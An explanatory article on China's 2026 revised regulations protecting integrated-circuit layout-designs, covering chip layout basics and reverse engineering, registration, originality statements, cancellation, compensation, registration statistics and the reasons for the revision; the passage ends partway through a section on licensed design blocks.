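# China's 2026 regulations on copied chip layouts

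## What did China issue, and what is a chip layout?

State Council Decree No. 842 revises China's rules on layout-designs, the three-dimensional arrangements of components and wiring inside computer chips. A person or company that creates an original layout-design ("layout" for short) and registers it gets the exclusive right to copy it and exploit it commercially, for a limited time and with some exceptions. The State Council, China's cabinet, adopted the revised text on 10 July 2026. Premier Li Qiang signed it on 23 July, the government published it on 3 August, and it took effect on 15 October.

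The State Council's *集成电路布图设计保护条例* (2026), or Regulations on the Protection of Layout-Designs of Integrated Circuits (the "2026 Regulations"), has 54 articles in six chapters, which cover general provisions, the exclusive right, registration, the exercise of the right, legal liability and supplementary provisions. Its predecessor, Decree No. 300 of April 2001 (the "2001 Regulations"), had 36 articles under much the same headings. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) keeps an English translation of the older text. The main definitions, the test of originality, the term of protection and the principal exceptions have hardly changed since 2001. Most of the new material concerns registration, cancellation (the removal of a registration that should not stand) and compensation.

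The office in charge is the China National Intellectual Property Administration (CNIPA), which registers layouts, cancels registrations and can also handle infringement disputes. Some of the working detail will be in separate implementing rules and examination guidelines. CNIPA released drafts of both on the day the decree was published, in its *Public Consultation on Supporting Rules and Normative Documents* (2026), and took comments until 3 September.

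### From specification to silicon

The design of a simple chip, such as one that controls a battery charger, begins with a specification of what the chip has to do. For example, it might have to cut off the current when the battery reaches 4.2 volts and switch it on again when the voltage has dropped. Engineers turn the specification into a circuit diagram, which shows the transistors, resistors and other components and how they connect, but not where each one sits on the chip.

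A layout specifies where on the silicon each transistor goes and how large it is, which wires run on which of the stacked metal layers, and where vertical connections, called vias, join one layer to the next. Two engineers who start from the same circuit diagram will usually produce different layouts, and the differences matter commercially. A compact layout yields more chips from the same piece of silicon, while a badly placed wire can slow the circuit down or disturb its neighbours. For the charger chip, engineers may do much of this work by hand. A large processor can have billions of transistors, so software does most of the placing under engineers' direction, using ready-made blocks called standard cells.

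The finished layout goes to the manufacturer as a computer file. Many chip companies own no factory and send the file to a foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs. The factory uses masks, plates that each carry the pattern for one manufacturing step. Goldberg (1993), in *Semiconductor Chip Protection as a Case Study*, describes the cycle. The manufacturer coats a wafer, a thin disc usually made of silicon, with a light-sensitive material and exposes it to light through a mask. Developing the coating washes part of it away. Chemicals then etch the bare areas, deposit material on them or soak into them. The manufacturer strips off the remaining coating and repeats the cycle with the next mask, building the chip in layers. Together, the masks describe the chip's whole three-dimensional structure.

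All this takes money and a great deal of expert time, yet anyone who buys the product and has the means to look inside can see the result. As Goldberg puts it, "each copy of the product carries its own blueprint with it". This is the economic case for a special right in layouts. WIPO's introductory guide, *Patent Expert Issues*, also argues that a new layout usually requires an enormous investment, while copying it may cost a fraction of that.

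### Working back from a finished chip

A copier who has only the finished chip has to reverse engineer it, which here means taking it apart and photographing its layers to learn how it is built. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a review of 187 publications on the subject, sets out the usual sequence of steps.

The copier needs several chips, because the process destroys them. Acid dissolves the plastic package and leaves the bare piece of silicon, called the die. The copier often cuts straight across one die at once to see what each layer is made of and how thick it is. The copier then removes the layers of other dies one at a time, using liquid chemicals, polishing or ion beams. The surface has to stay flat, and the removal has to stop before it damages the layer below. A scanning electron microscope photographs each exposed layer in a grid, because a single image covers only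 a small part of the area. Hepp, Ludwig and colleagues (2026), in *CRESS*, put the number of images at up to 1,000. Software joins the images into a mosaic, aligns the mosaics of successive layers into a stack, and identifies the wires, vias and transistors.

Someone who wants the same chip can convert the marked-up images into a layout file, for instance in the common GDSII format, and have masks made from it. Someone who wants to know how the chip works can extract a netlist, a list of the chip's logic gates and their connections, and may then draw a new layout for the same circuit. Both routes can produce chips that do the same job, but the law treats them differently because the exclusive right covers the arrangement, not the function.

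In 1993, according to Goldberg, specialist firms would strip a chip and deliver cross-sections, layouts and an analysis of the materials for $10,000 to $30,000. Chips in production at the time had somewhat more than a million transistors. Karadağ and colleagues now describe work that requires multi-million-dollar equipment and scarce skilled staff. Dust or uneven etching can ruin an image, and people still have to correct software errors by hand. Most of the studies they reviewed that name a manufacturing generation cover those between 180 and 28 nanometres, which the industry introduced between 1999 and 2010. Only four cover FinFETs, the transistor type that followed, and none covers the newest type. Since the review is limited to published research, it is weak evidence of what a well-funded company or a state laboratory can do, but it suggests that "cheap to copy" describes a charger controller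 far better than a leading-edge processor. The copier also still has to pay for manufacturing, a cost Goldberg already considered substantial.

Foundries and design subcontractors could copy a layout without using a microscope, because they handle layout data as part of their normal work. Hepp and colleagues include both among the possible attackers in their scoring system.

### The definitions in Article 3

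Article 3 of the 2026 Regulations fixes the vocabulary. In translation, its main definitions are these:

- An integrated circuit is an intermediate or final product on a semiconductor base. It combines, in or on that base, two or more components, at least one of them active, with some or all of their interconnections, in order to perform an electronic function.
- A layout-design is the three-dimensional arrangement of those components and interconnections in an integrated circuit, or such an arrangement prepared for the manufacture of one.
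- Copying is the act of reproducing a layout-design or an integrated circuit that contains it.
- Commercial exploitation is the act of importing, selling or otherwise providing, for commercial purposes, a protected layout-design, an integrated circuit that contains it, or an article that contains such a circuit.

An active component is one that can switch or amplify a current, such as a transistor. The second half of the layout definition covers the design file, so a layout can qualify before anyone has made a chip from it. Copying includes manufacture, so a factory that makes chips from somebody else's layout is copying it even if nobody has redrawn any of it. Commercial exploitation extends well down the supply chain. For example, a company that imports finished battery chargers is exploiting the layout of the controller chip inside them, quite possibly without knowing that it exists. The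 decree has a separate rule for that situation.

China's wording closely follows the Washington Treaty of 1989, a WIPO agreement on integrated circuits. The treaty never entered into force, but most of its substance became binding through the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS. Article 35 of TRIPS, which the U.S. Copyright Office's *Appendix S* reproduces, requires members to protect layouts in accordance with the treaty's main articles.

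The new part of Article 3 is its last paragraph, under which layouts of chips that integrate photonic, quantum or similar functions "may" receive protection. Photonic chips process signals as light, so a definition based on an "electronic function" fits them badly. Huang (2026), in *Major Revisions to China's Protection System for Layout-Designs of Integrated Circuits*, a commentary that CNIPA published with the decree, ranks this as the most important change. That seems to overstate its importance, because Huang also reports that such layouts already obtained protection case by case. The paragraph gives CNIPA's existing practice a firmer legal basis.

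To earn the right, a layout that meets the definition must also be original. Article 6 requires it to be the creator's own intellectual work and not a conventional design, meaning one that layout creators and chip manufacturers generally recognised as standard when the layout was created. A combination of conventional parts can qualify if the combination as a whole meets this test. Article 11 gives the holder control over copying the whole layout "or any original part" of it, and over commercial exploitation.

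### One chip, four kinds of protection

China Daily's *China Strengthens IP Protection on Integrated Circuit Layout Design* (2026) explains that Chinese law treats the layout right as separate from patents and copyright. The charger controller shows how the three differ.

Suppose its designers have found a new way of sensing that the battery is nearly full. If the method qualifies for a patent, the patent can stop competitors from using it in any chip, however they arrange the transistors. The layout right does not protect the method, because Article 7 excludes ideas, processes, methods of operation and mathematical concepts. A rival may therefore sell a controller that does exactly the same job with a layout of its own. Even an identical layout is lawful if the rival created it independently, whereas independent invention is generally not a defense to patent infringement.

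Copyright would cover any program stored in the controller and the text of the data sheet. Trade-secret law would cover what a buyer cannot find out by examining the chip, such as the foundry's process settings or the drawings for next year's model, for as long as the company keeps them confidential. In China, trade secrets fall under a different statute, the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, and different officials handle them. The market regulator's new Provisions on the Protection of Trade Secrets (国家市场监督管理总局, *商业秘密保护规定*, 2026) took effect on 1 June 2026 and put local market-supervision departments in charge of enforcement in their areas.

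The four can apply to different aspects of one product at the same time, but the older three protect the arrangement itself poorly. WIPO notes that most layouts involve a lot of skilled work but no inventive step, so they normally can't be patented. Secrecy is hard to maintain once the chip is on sale, because inspection reveals the layout. Copyright looked more promising, and Goldberg recounts how American chip makers pressed Congress from the late 1970s to extend it to masks. US copyright law does not ordinarily protect the functional design of useful articles, and the proposals would have made an exception for masks. They failed partly because of the limits their drafters placed on the protection and partly because it was unclear how the new provisions related to the rest of the Copyright Act. Congress instead passed a separate statute in 1984 with a ten-year term and a broad exception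 for reverse engineering, both of which are also features of China's regulations.

### Registration and term

The exclusive right to a layout arises only when CNIPA registers it, and Article 12 explicitly excludes unregistered layouts from protection. CNIPA will not register a layout once two years have passed since it was first commercially exploited anywhere in the world.

Under Article 17, the right lasts ten years from the date of the application or the first commercial exploitation anywhere in the world, whichever came first. In any case, protection ends 15 years after the layout is completed. If the charger company finished its layout in March 2026, began selling the chip in June 2027 and applied in January 2028, the ten years would run from the first sale and end in June 2037. If it instead applied in March 2034, with no sales before then, the ten years would run until 2044, but the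 15-year limit would end protection in March 2041, after seven years.

### Not a ban on copycat chips

The decree does not require chips on sale in China to be original, or provide for the state to punish companies whose chips are not. Readers could reasonably conclude otherwise from some of the press coverage. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *China cracks down on copycat chip designs with new regulations and penalties*, for example, continues with the claim that the new guidelines "enforce originality and independent development".

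A layout must be original to qualify for the exclusive right, and applicants must now file a new document, a statement of originality, to support this. But none of the 54 articles requires a layout to be original or registered before the chip can be made or sold. A company whose controller has an entirely conventional layout can keep selling it but has no exclusive right in the layout. Copying a layout can break these rules only if someone else has validly registered it and its term has not expired, although a patent or some other right may still prevent the copying of an unregistered or expired layout.

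The Tom's Hardware article is more accurate than its headline, since it describes the aim as making it harder to get legal protection for copied designs. It also suggests that the authorities will be able to determine whether a chip was designed and built in China. That is doubtful, because none of the filing documents listed in the decree cover the place of manufacture. The article also discusses production abroad, but the decree has no rule on it.

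The "penalties" are mainly compensation that the copier pays to the right holder. Punitive damages, the higher sums available for wilful infringement in serious circumstances, also go to the right holder. CNIPA can order an infringer to stop and can confiscate and destroy the infringing goods, but the decree gives it no power to fine copiers. The punishments in Articles 48 and 49 apply only to patent agencies that leak their clients' layouts and to officials who leak layouts or abuse their office.

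The decree is not a trade measure either. AsiaOne's *China steps up protection for chip designs in revised regulations* (2026) notes that the changes are not export controls. USITO's *China Revises Regulations on the Protection of Layout Designs of Integrated Circuits*, a notice from a US technology-industry office, finds no new technology-transfer requirements and no restrictions on foreign companies' market access.

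### Changes from 2001 to 2026

| Subject | 2001 Regulations | 2026 Regulations |
|---|---|---|
| Photonic and quantum chips | No provision | May receive protection |
| Good faith and abuse of rights | No provision | Duty of good faith; ban on abuse |
| Basis of an application | No provision | Genuine creative activity |
| Statement of originality | Not required | Required |
| Grounds for rejection at preliminary examination | Not listed | Obvious failure of listed requirements |
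| Who can start a cancellation | CNIPA | CNIPA or any person |
| Effect of cancellation | No provision | Right treated as never having existed |
| Reference for the extent of protection | No provision | Registered copies or drawings |
| Basis of compensation | Holder's loss or infringer's profit | Loss or profit; failing both, a multiple of the licence fee |
| Punitive damages | None | One to five times the ordinary amount |
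| Rewards for an organisation's design staff | No provision | Reasonable rewards and remuneration |
| Licences | Written contract | Written contract, filed with CNIPA within three months |
| Use of the right as collateral | No provision | Registration with CNIPA |

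## Why did China revise rules that had stood since 2001?

Officials gave short, general reasons in an interview that the state news agency Xinhua published on 3 August and CNIPA (2026) reposted as *Officials of the Ministry of Justice and the CNIPA Answer Press Questions*. They said that China's leadership attaches great importance to intellectual property in emerging fields. They also said that the 2001 Regulations had encouraged innovation, but that the technology and the industry had since developed so fast that the rules needed revision "to better meet practical needs". The revision was meant to carry out the leadership's decisions on intellectual property, to tackle "current salient problems" while writing proven practices into law, and to align the rules with other laws and treaties.

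The officials did not say what the salient problems were, cited no figures or cases, and did not mention the United States. The order of their answers is a small clue, because the first change they named was the rule that an application must rest on genuine creative activity, with its ban on fraud, and they discussed compensation only later.

The third aim is the easiest to check, because the layout rules had clearly fallen behind patent law. *Legal support for IPs to be bolstered*, a China Daily report (Cao, 2026), notes that China revised its Patent Law and the supporting regulations between 2021 and 2025 and set up a system of punitive damages. *Latest Developments in China's Protection System for Layout-Designs of Integrated Circuits* (Cui, 2026), another of the commentaries CNIPA published with the decree, points out that the new compensation rules draw on the Patent Law and that the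 new cancellation procedure closely resembles the one for invalidating a patent. Much of the revision therefore brings the layout rules into line with patent law, and would probably have come eventually whatever happened in the chip industry.

### What the registration figures show

The yearly totals below come from CNIPA's *Table 10 Statistics on Registration of Layout Designs of Integrated Circuit* (2026). The figures for foreign applications come from CNIPA's statistical yearbook for 2025 and the 2020 edition.

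| Year | Applications | Of which foreign | Certificates issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2014 | 11,117 | 1,006 | 10,089 |
| 2015 | 2,058 | 88 | 1,800 |
| 2016 | 2,360 | 119 | 2,154 |
| 2017 | 3,228 | 54 | 2,670 |
| 2018 | 4,431 | 85 | 3,815 |
| 2019 | 8,319 | 96 | 6,614 |
| 2020 | 14,375 | 78 | 11,727 |
| 2021 | 20,353 | 79 | 13,087 |
| 2022 | 14,403 | 60 | 9,106 |
| 2023 | 12,503 | 58 | 11,316 |
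| 2024 | 11,506 | 61 | 10,608 |
| 2025 | 11,482 | 22 | 10,302 |
| Total | 116,135 | 1,806 | 93,288 |

CNIPA received more applications in 2025 than in the first 14 years combined. Annual applications more than quadrupled between 2018 and 2021, then fell by 44% over the next four years. Foreign companies did not contribute to the growth. Their share of applications fell from 9% in the years up to 2014 to 0.2% in 2025.

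During the boom from 2020 to 2022, CNIPA issued 69 certificates for every 100 applications. From 2023 to 2025, it issued 91. The ratio for any single year is rough because CNIPA may issue a certificate the year after the application, but the contrast over longer periods is clear. The three boom years account for about two-thirds of the gap between applications and certificates since 2001. One would expect such a gap if the boom had brought in many bad filings, but the table can't prove that it did, because it doesn't separate applications that CNIPA rejected from those that applicants withdrew or that are still pending.

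CNIPA's table shows that applications fell by 8% and certificates by 6% in 2024. ip fray's *China's revised chip layout rules bring a patent-style revocation route* cites a trade newspaper's report that registrations rose by 11.8% that year, but CNIPA's numbers deserve more weight because CNIPA keeps the register.

Disputes are much harder to count. CNIPA's table has no column for cancellations or infringement cases, and there appears to be no public series for lawsuits either. The best official statement dates from 2015, when China's intellectual property office proposed detailed rules for cancellation. It said that more than 10,000 layouts were on the register and that cancellation cases were "gradually increasing", but gave no number of cases. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell what share of registered layouts has ever been used to stop a copier, which would be the most direct measure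 of whether the 2001 system worked.

### Vague rights and a closed door

The clearest defect of the old system was that applicants did not have to say which parts of a layout were original. Suppose the maker of the battery-charger chip had registered its layout in 2020. It would have filed drawings of the whole layout, most of which was probably conventional. CNIPA would have registered the layout without testing its originality, because layout registrations do not undergo substantive examination, according to *CNIPA Releases Draft Amendment to the Regulations* by the patent law firm SLW.

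Three years later a rival brings out a similar chip. The first company can compare the two, find the area where they match, and tell the court that this area is the original part of its layout. The rival could not have learned from the register beforehand that the company would claim this area. The court has to decide, probably with the help of expensive experts, what the right covers and whether other designers already regarded that arrangement as standard in 2020.

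Li (2026), of the Institute of Law at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, writes in *The Statement-of-Originality System for Layout-Designs of Integrated Circuits* that determining originality was difficult and costly, and sometimes impossible. This is strong language for a commentary that CNIPA itself published. Because of the vagueness, a holder with a good layout had trouble proving what it owned, while a holder with a poor one could stretch its claim to fit the defendant's chip. Li also mentions "fishing enforcement", in which a right holder lures others into infringing and then sues them, but gives no examples, so it is unclear how common this was.

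The other defect was that only CNIPA could start the cancellation of a registration that should never have been granted, while outsiders could only write in to suggest it, as Cui explains. Under CNIPA's 2022 guide to cancellation, the procedure began when CNIPA found that a registration broke the rules. CNIPA then invited the holder to respond and sent the holder its reasoned decision. The guide's account of these steps gives no role to the person who raised the problem. The 2001 text also allowed a holder to go to court over a cancellation, but gave no such right to an outsider whose suggestion CNIPA had ignored.

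The authorities already knew about these problems. The office began work on its detailed cancellation rules in April 2014, sent questionnaires to chip companies and to courts that had tried layout cases, and visited some of them. In its 2015 explanation, the office conceded that the existing provisions were too general to work well in practice. It listed as open questions how a cancellation should start, how the examination should run, and what standard of originality should apply. The resulting 19-article draft apparently never took effect, since the 2022 guide cites only the 2001 Regulations and their original implementing rules as its legal basis.

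Newer kinds of chip added another difficulty. According to Huang, whose commentary gives no totals, applications for layouts containing photonic and quantum devices began to rise in 2022 and reached a large scale after 2024. If so, their share of the register grew while total applications fell. Huang expected that a definition written for electronic circuits would eventually lead CNIPA and the courts to apply different standards to these layouts.

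### Registration for tax relief and status

A layout registration can be worth having even if its owner never intends to sue. Chinese authorities grant tax relief and other benefits partly based on how much intellectual property a company owns, and a registration counts towards the total.

In the most concrete example, Shanghai's economy and informatization commission asks chip design companies and makers of design software to prove that they hold at least eight granted invention patents, layout registrations or software copyrights connected with their main business. The commission's list of supporting documents also includes accounts and social-insurance records for the year of the tax settlement, so it is almost certainly part of an application for tax relief.

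Announcement No. 45 of 2020, which the Ministry of Finance issued with the tax administration and two other departments, exempts chip design companies that the state encourages from income tax for two years, starting with their first profitable year, and halves the normal 25% rate for the next three. A company with a taxable profit of 10 million yuan in each of those five years would save 8.75 million yuan in total.

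Local authorities also rank layout rights highly. Shenzhen's notes on intellectual-property indicators put them in "Class I", together with invention patents and nationally approved new drugs. Software copyrights and utility models, a simpler kind of patent, are in Class II. An invention patent must pass an examination that takes 15 months on average, according to Cao, but a layout registration received the same ranking without one. The Shenzhen notes exclude rights that were transferred less than a year earlier, presumably because officials had seen companies buying rights in order to qualify, or expected them to.

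So the incentive was real and easy to act on, but it is less certain that it explains the boom. The scale is plausible, since a thousand companies filing eight layouts each would produce 8,000 applications. The timing fits only partly, because the 2020 tax announcement came before the 2021 peak but after applications had already risen by 88% in 2019. The chip industry was also expanding, and companies with more products have more layouts to register even without the incentive.

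The Shanghai list is also evidence against the simplest version of the theory, in which empty companies register meaningless layouts to collect the benefits. A shell company would struggle to meet the list's requirements, which include a test report or user report on an actual chip, one or two sales contracts with major customers and details of research staff. A more plausible case is a real chip company that already has five patents and registers three minor layouts to reach eight. Those three registrations would be lawful if the layouts were original, but they would be weak evidence of the designs' value.

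To test properly for padding, researchers would need to match the register against the lists of companies receiving relief and look for clusters of filings shortly before the deadlines. Without such a study, the evidence supports a motive for padding but doesn't show how many of the 93,288 registrations resulted from that motive.

### From the 2024 draft to the decree

CNIPA published a draft revision on 26 December 2024 and took comments until 9 February 2025. According to MLex's *China unveils draft revisions to rules protecting integrated circuit layout designs* (2024), the draft's explanatory statement begins with the aim of defining the scope of the exclusive right more clearly. The unclear scope is the defect that Li describes.

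The government then took about a year and a half to finish the text. China's national work plans for intellectual property, *2025年知识产权强国建设推进计划* (2025) and *2026年知识产权强国建设推进计划*, both begin by assigning CNIPA and the Ministry of Justice to speed up the revision of the Trademark Law and the layout regulations. Being listed first is only a weak sign of urgency, since both plans routinely start with legislation and the 2026 plan has 106 items. Cao reports that CNIPA's head, Shen Changyu, again promised in January 2026 to push the amendments forward. The State Council adopted the final text in July.

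The text had changed a good deal by then. The National Law Review printed a machine translation of the draft beside the 2001 rules, and a comparison with the decree as adopted turns up these main differences:

| Subject | December 2024 draft | 2026 Regulations |
|---|---|---|
| Photonic and quantum chips | No provision | May receive protection |
| Basis of an application | Good faith | Good faith and genuine creative activity |
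| Content of the copies or drawings | All information on the layout | Necessary information |
| Statement of originality | Original areas, design points, functions and the reasons for originality | Original areas, design points and functions |
| Applicant's chance to reply before a rejection | No provision | Required |
| Start of the right | Takes effect from the application date | Arises on registration; no backdating |
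| Compensation if loss, profit and licence fee are all hard to determine | Up to RMB 5 million | No provision |
| Infringer's account books | Court may order the infringer to produce them | No provision |
| Court orders before a lawsuit | Stopping the infringement, freezing property, preserving evidence | No provision |
| Provincial intellectual property offices | Manage layout rights locally and mediate some disputes | No provision |
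| Leaks by patent agencies | Duty of confidentiality | Duty of confidentiality, with penalties |

Compared with the draft, right holders lose most in the rules on compensation and evidence. The draft would have let a court award up to RMB 5 million (roughly US$700,000) when nobody could establish the holder's loss, the infringer's profit or a licence fee. It would also have let the court set the amount with reference to the holder's claims and evidence if the infringer refused to hand over its accounts or supplied false ones.

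The 2026 regulations leave out the draft's entire article on court orders before a lawsuit. That article contained a new provision on preserving evidence and an older one, in force since 2001, that let a rights holder ask a court to stop an infringement and freeze property before suing.

The officials gave no reasons for any of these cuts. Their answers of 3 August describe what the decree contains and do not mention the draft. The missing article may have been cut as redundant, because China's Civil Procedure Law already has general rules on preserving evidence and on urgent orders. That would not explain the RMB 5 million, because that law does not set compensation.

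Several other changes help applicants. Applicants no longer have to explain why their layout is original or file all the information about it, and CNIPA must hear them before it rejects an application. Chip companies probably welcomed this, since Cui notes that they inevitably worry about disclosure when they have to show the original parts of a layout clearly. The new penalties for leaks address the same concern. The officials said nothing about the comments they had received from Chinese companies or foreign trade bodies, so it is only a guess that the industry asked for these changes during the consultation.

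The new requirement of genuine creative activity suggests a different reason for the revision. The draft already required good faith and allowed CNIPA to reject or cancel a registration for lack of it. The decree keeps good faith as a general duty, but in the lists of grounds for rejection and cancellation it substitutes the rule on genuine creative activity, which includes a ban on falsification. CNIPA can apply that rule more directly to an invented or borrowed layout. Someone involved in the drafting evidently thought such filings were a problem worth addressing explicitly, which adds a little weight to the suspicion of padding.

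Two smaller additions concern the state's interests. The ban on abuse of rights now covers harm to the "national interest", while the draft mentioned only the public interest and the rights of others. Chinese owners who transfer a layout right abroad must now follow "relevant state provisions" as well as laws and administrative regulations.

### Industrial policy and the US restrictions

The defects of the old system were on record by 2015, so they do not explain why the government acted when it did. Most outside commentators point to China's rivalry with the United States. AsiaOne reports that successive US restrictions have limited China's access to advanced chip-design software and manufacturing equipment, and that the Chinese industry has sped up its work on domestic alternatives. *China tightens chip layout design protection to strengthen domestic semiconductor innovation* (Chen, 2026),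 an article in the Taiwanese trade newspaper DIGITIMES, links the revision directly to this work. AsiaOne also mentions the revision alongside proposals to keep strategically important technology in China, which the Financial Times reported in July.

These explanations are inferences from context. Of the texts CNIPA published with the decree, Huang's commentary comes closest to an industrial argument. Huang quotes the 15th Five-Year Plan, which calls for progress in high-end chips and technologies that combine electronics with optics. Huang argues that conventional transistors are approaching their physical limits, so competition will move to new architectures and materials, and that China's rules should protect the results. Huang does not mention US restrictions.

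Beijing's interest in the industry also predates the broad US controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, which began in October 2022. A government policy outline of June 2014, which ip fray cites, already called chips strategic and fundamental to economic development and national security. The US controls may well have made the revision more urgent, but they cannot have started the whole project.

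It is also unclear how layout rights would help against US restrictions. At most, a registration gives a company a claim against a competitor that copies the finished chip, not access to the software or machines it cannot buy. Since domestic applicants now file nearly all applications, most companies bringing such claims will be Chinese, as presumably will many of their opponents. US restrictions could even increase the need for such claims, because companies that cannot get the most advanced manufacturing have to compete on older processes, where reverse engineering is cheaper.

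Figures on that competition are poor. GMT8 Press' *By 2026, our country has registered over 40,000 integrated circuit-related enterprises* (2026) reports 166,000 new chip-related companies in 2025, 19.8% more than in 2024, based on data from the business-data service Qichacha. The count includes every business with some connection to chips, and only a small fraction can be designing them. Layout applications barely changed in 2025, so the new companies do not seem to have brought many new layouts.

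Alfredo Montufar-Helu, a Beijing-based managing director at the consultancy Ankura China Advisors, told AsiaOne that Beijing wants to "screen out low-quality claims" and distinguish companies with real technological ability from the rest. Parts of the supporting argument are too strong, because the decree does not raise the standard of originality, and an applicant who acts in bad faith risks losing the registration but not a fine. The central idea still fits the evidence better than an explanation based on US restrictions alone. It would account for the rule on genuine creative activity, the statement of originality and the opening of cancellation to outsiders. It also makes sense of the link with tax relief, because if officials in Shanghai and Shenzhen treat a registration as a sign of technical ability, the government has its own reason to want a reliable register.

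## What must an applicant show, and how can a registration be cancelled?

Under the 2026 Regulations, CNIPA still registers layouts without deciding whether they are original. The main safeguards are that every applicant must now file a statement of originality and that anyone can now request cancellation.

### Filing an application

An applicant must comply with Article 20's rule on genuine creative activity and file the documents listed in Article 22: an application form, copies or drawings of the layout, a statement of originality and any other material that CNIPA prescribes. An applicant who has already begun exploiting the layout commercially must also submit a sample of the chip. CNIPA's 2001 Implementing Rules required the same documents, except for the statement of originality.

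The charger company in the earlier example applied in January 2028, seven months after its first sale, so it would have to supply sample chips as well as drawings. CNIPA or a court can open the samples years later to check whether the drawings match the product. A company that applies before it sells anything has only its drawings on file.

Article 23 requires the copies or drawings to contain the necessary information about the layout and to show its original parts clearly. An image that shows where the main blocks sit, but not the individual transistors and wires, would be enough if the layout's originality lies in the placement of the blocks, but not if it lies in how 24 strips of one transistor fit together.

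The two-year filing period in Article 26 starts at the first commercial exploitation, so it ends in June 2029 for the charger company. The period may start earlier than a company expects, because commercial exploitation includes "otherwise providing" a chip for commercial purposes. Giving trial chips to a possible customer could count.

Applicants who miss the two-year filing limit cannot have their rights restored, because Article 33 explicitly excludes that limit. The article does let applicants ask CNIPA to restore rights they lost by missing most other deadlines. If an event beyond their control caused the delay, they must ask within two months of the obstacle ending and within two years of the missed deadline. If they had another good reason, they usually have two months from CNIPA's notice.

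### A statement of originality for the charger chip

Article 24 requires the statement to identify the original areas of the layout, their main design points and the corresponding functions. An applicant who considers the layout original as a whole must explain this specifically.

Suppose the charger controller has five blocks: a large power transistor that carries the charging current, a current sensor, a voltage detector, a clock and some control logic. The engineers worked out new arrangements for the power transistor, the sensor and the detector, and followed standard practice for the rest. Their statement might contain these entries:

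| Original area | Main design points | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Power transistor and current sensor: lower half of the chip, from the silicon up to metal layer 3 | The power transistor consists of 24 parallel strips. Four small sensing transistors sit in the gaps after strips 3, 9, 15 and 21. Their wires cross the strips at right angles on metal layer 2 and meet at the centre line. | Measures the charging current accurately even when one side of the chip is hotter than the other |
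| Voltage detector: upper left corner, from the silicon up to metal layer 3 | The resistors that divide the battery voltage fold around the comparator on three sides. A grounded plate on metal layer 3 covers both. | Detects 4.2 volts without disturbance from the power transistor |

These entries describe where things are. Article 7 does not protect ideas, such as putting a sensor inside a power transistor, so a rival could do the same with a different arrangement. If the company had written only that "the current sensor has an optimised layout that improves accuracy", it would have described a function without identifying any design points, and CNIPA should object.

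The company might prefer a broader entry, such as "sensing transistors sit in the gaps of the power transistor". That would cover more of its rivals' chips, but it is close to a bare idea and probably describes layouts that were already conventional. Li points out that the holder can no longer expand its claims at will in later proceedings, so a cautious applicant would describe each area precisely and leave none out.

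CNIPA's draft of new Implementing Rules would add the condition that the original part of a layout should include a module area that can perform an independent function, according to a summary by the state broadcaster China Central Television (CCTV, 2026). The current sensor would meet this condition. The grounded plate probably would not if the company claimed it alone, but the company could still claim the whole voltage detector, with the plate as one of its design points.

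The condition would stop applicants from claiming fragments that appear in thousands of chips, and it would give courts a recognisable unit to compare. But it is hard to reconcile with Article 11 of the decree, which protects "any" original part of a layout and sets no minimum size. A holder with a small but original arrangement could argue that CNIPA's rules cannot remove protection granted by the State Council's decree.

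### What CNIPA checks before registration

CNIPA first decides whether to accept the papers. Under the old rules, according to its service guide (CNIPA, 2017), it turned applications away if the form or drawings were missing, if the chip was already on the market and no sample was included, or if the items did not match one another.

Preliminary examination follows. The examiner looks for obvious failures, and only under the provisions that Article 27 lists. The grounds for cancelling a registration later, in Article 30, are wider:

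| Requirement | Ground for rejecting an application, if the failure is obvious | Ground for cancelling a registration |
|---|---|---|
| Meets the definitions of chip and layout (Article 3) | Yes | Yes |
| Creator is eligible for protection in China (Article 4) | Not listed | Yes |
| Originality (Article 6) | Not listed | Yes |
| Claims no ideas, processes or methods (Article 7) | Yes | Yes |
| Term of protection (Article 17) | Not listed | Yes |
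| Genuine creative activity (Article 20) | Yes | Yes |
| Copies or drawings show the original parts (Article 23) | Yes | Yes |
| Adequate statement of originality (Article 24) | Yes | Yes |
| Two-year filing limit (Article 26) | Not listed, but Article 26 itself bars registration | Yes |

Lack of originality is not a ground for rejection, so an examiner who recognises a textbook layout cannot reject it under Article 6. The examiner could use Article 20 if there were signs that the applicant had fabricated the design history or taken the layout from someone else, or Article 24 if the statement named no real design points. An application for an entirely conventional layout would probably be accepted if its statement were well written.

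When examiners find an obvious failure, they must notify the applicant and set a period for a reply or a correction. CNIPA treats the application as withdrawn if the applicant does not reply, and rejects it if the reply does not solve the problem. The charger company could, for example, replace its vague sentence about an "optimised layout" with the entry in the table. Limits on such corrections are important because an applicant could otherwise add original areas that it had not thought of when it applied. The draft Implementing Rules contain more detailed provisions on amendments.

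If the examiner finds no ground for rejection, CNIPA registers the layout, issues a certificate and publishes an announcement. A rejected applicant has three months from the notice of rejection to request a review by CNIPA, and can challenge the result in court. The old Implementing Rules assigned reviews and cancellations to CNIPA's Patent Reexamination Board. The draft replaces the board's name with CNIPA's to reflect a reorganisation of government bodies.

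### The test of originality

Under Article 6, a layout must be its creator's own work and must not have been conventional at the time. A textbook amplifier therefore doesn't qualify, even if the engineer drew it without looking at the textbook. An unusual amplifier traced from a rival's layout doesn't qualify either, because it is the rival's work.

The test is easier to pass than the one for patents. The layout does not have to work better than earlier ones or solve a technical problem in a new way. Nor does it have to be new in the patent sense, because a design is conventional only if layout creators and chip manufacturers *generally recognised* it as such. One obscure chip from 2021 with the same arrangement of sensing transistors would normally be enough to deny a patent on that arrangement. It might also show where the charger company got the arrangement, but it would not show that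 the industry regarded it as standard. Textbooks, a foundry's design manuals or similar chips from several companies would be better evidence of that.

Originality depends on the state of the industry when the engineers created the layout. If the charger company finished its layout in March 2026, the layout would still be original even if half the industry had adopted the arrangement by 2030. The company should keep dated design files, because a challenge may come years after the engineers have moved on.

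The rule on combinations would matter if the charger company had used only standard blocks but arranged them around the power transistor so that all the connection points fit on two sides and the chip fits a narrower package. The company would then have to explain this arrangement in its statement, because Article 24 does not let an applicant simply assert that the whole is original.

The decree sets no standard for how much a combination must differ from the usual ones to be original. Almost every chip combines familiar blocks in a way that no other chip exactly repeats. If any difference were enough, nearly every layout that its owner had not copied would be original, and the ban on conventional designs would have little effect. CNIPA and the courts will have to develop a standard from cases.

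### Licensed blocks, automated layouts and traced chips

Chip companies often buy parts of a layout ready-made. Suppose the charger company adds a USB interface block licensed from a design house. The licence lets the company use the block, but the block is not the company's own intellectual work, so the company should not list the block's interior as original. It can still list the current sensor and the voltage detector.

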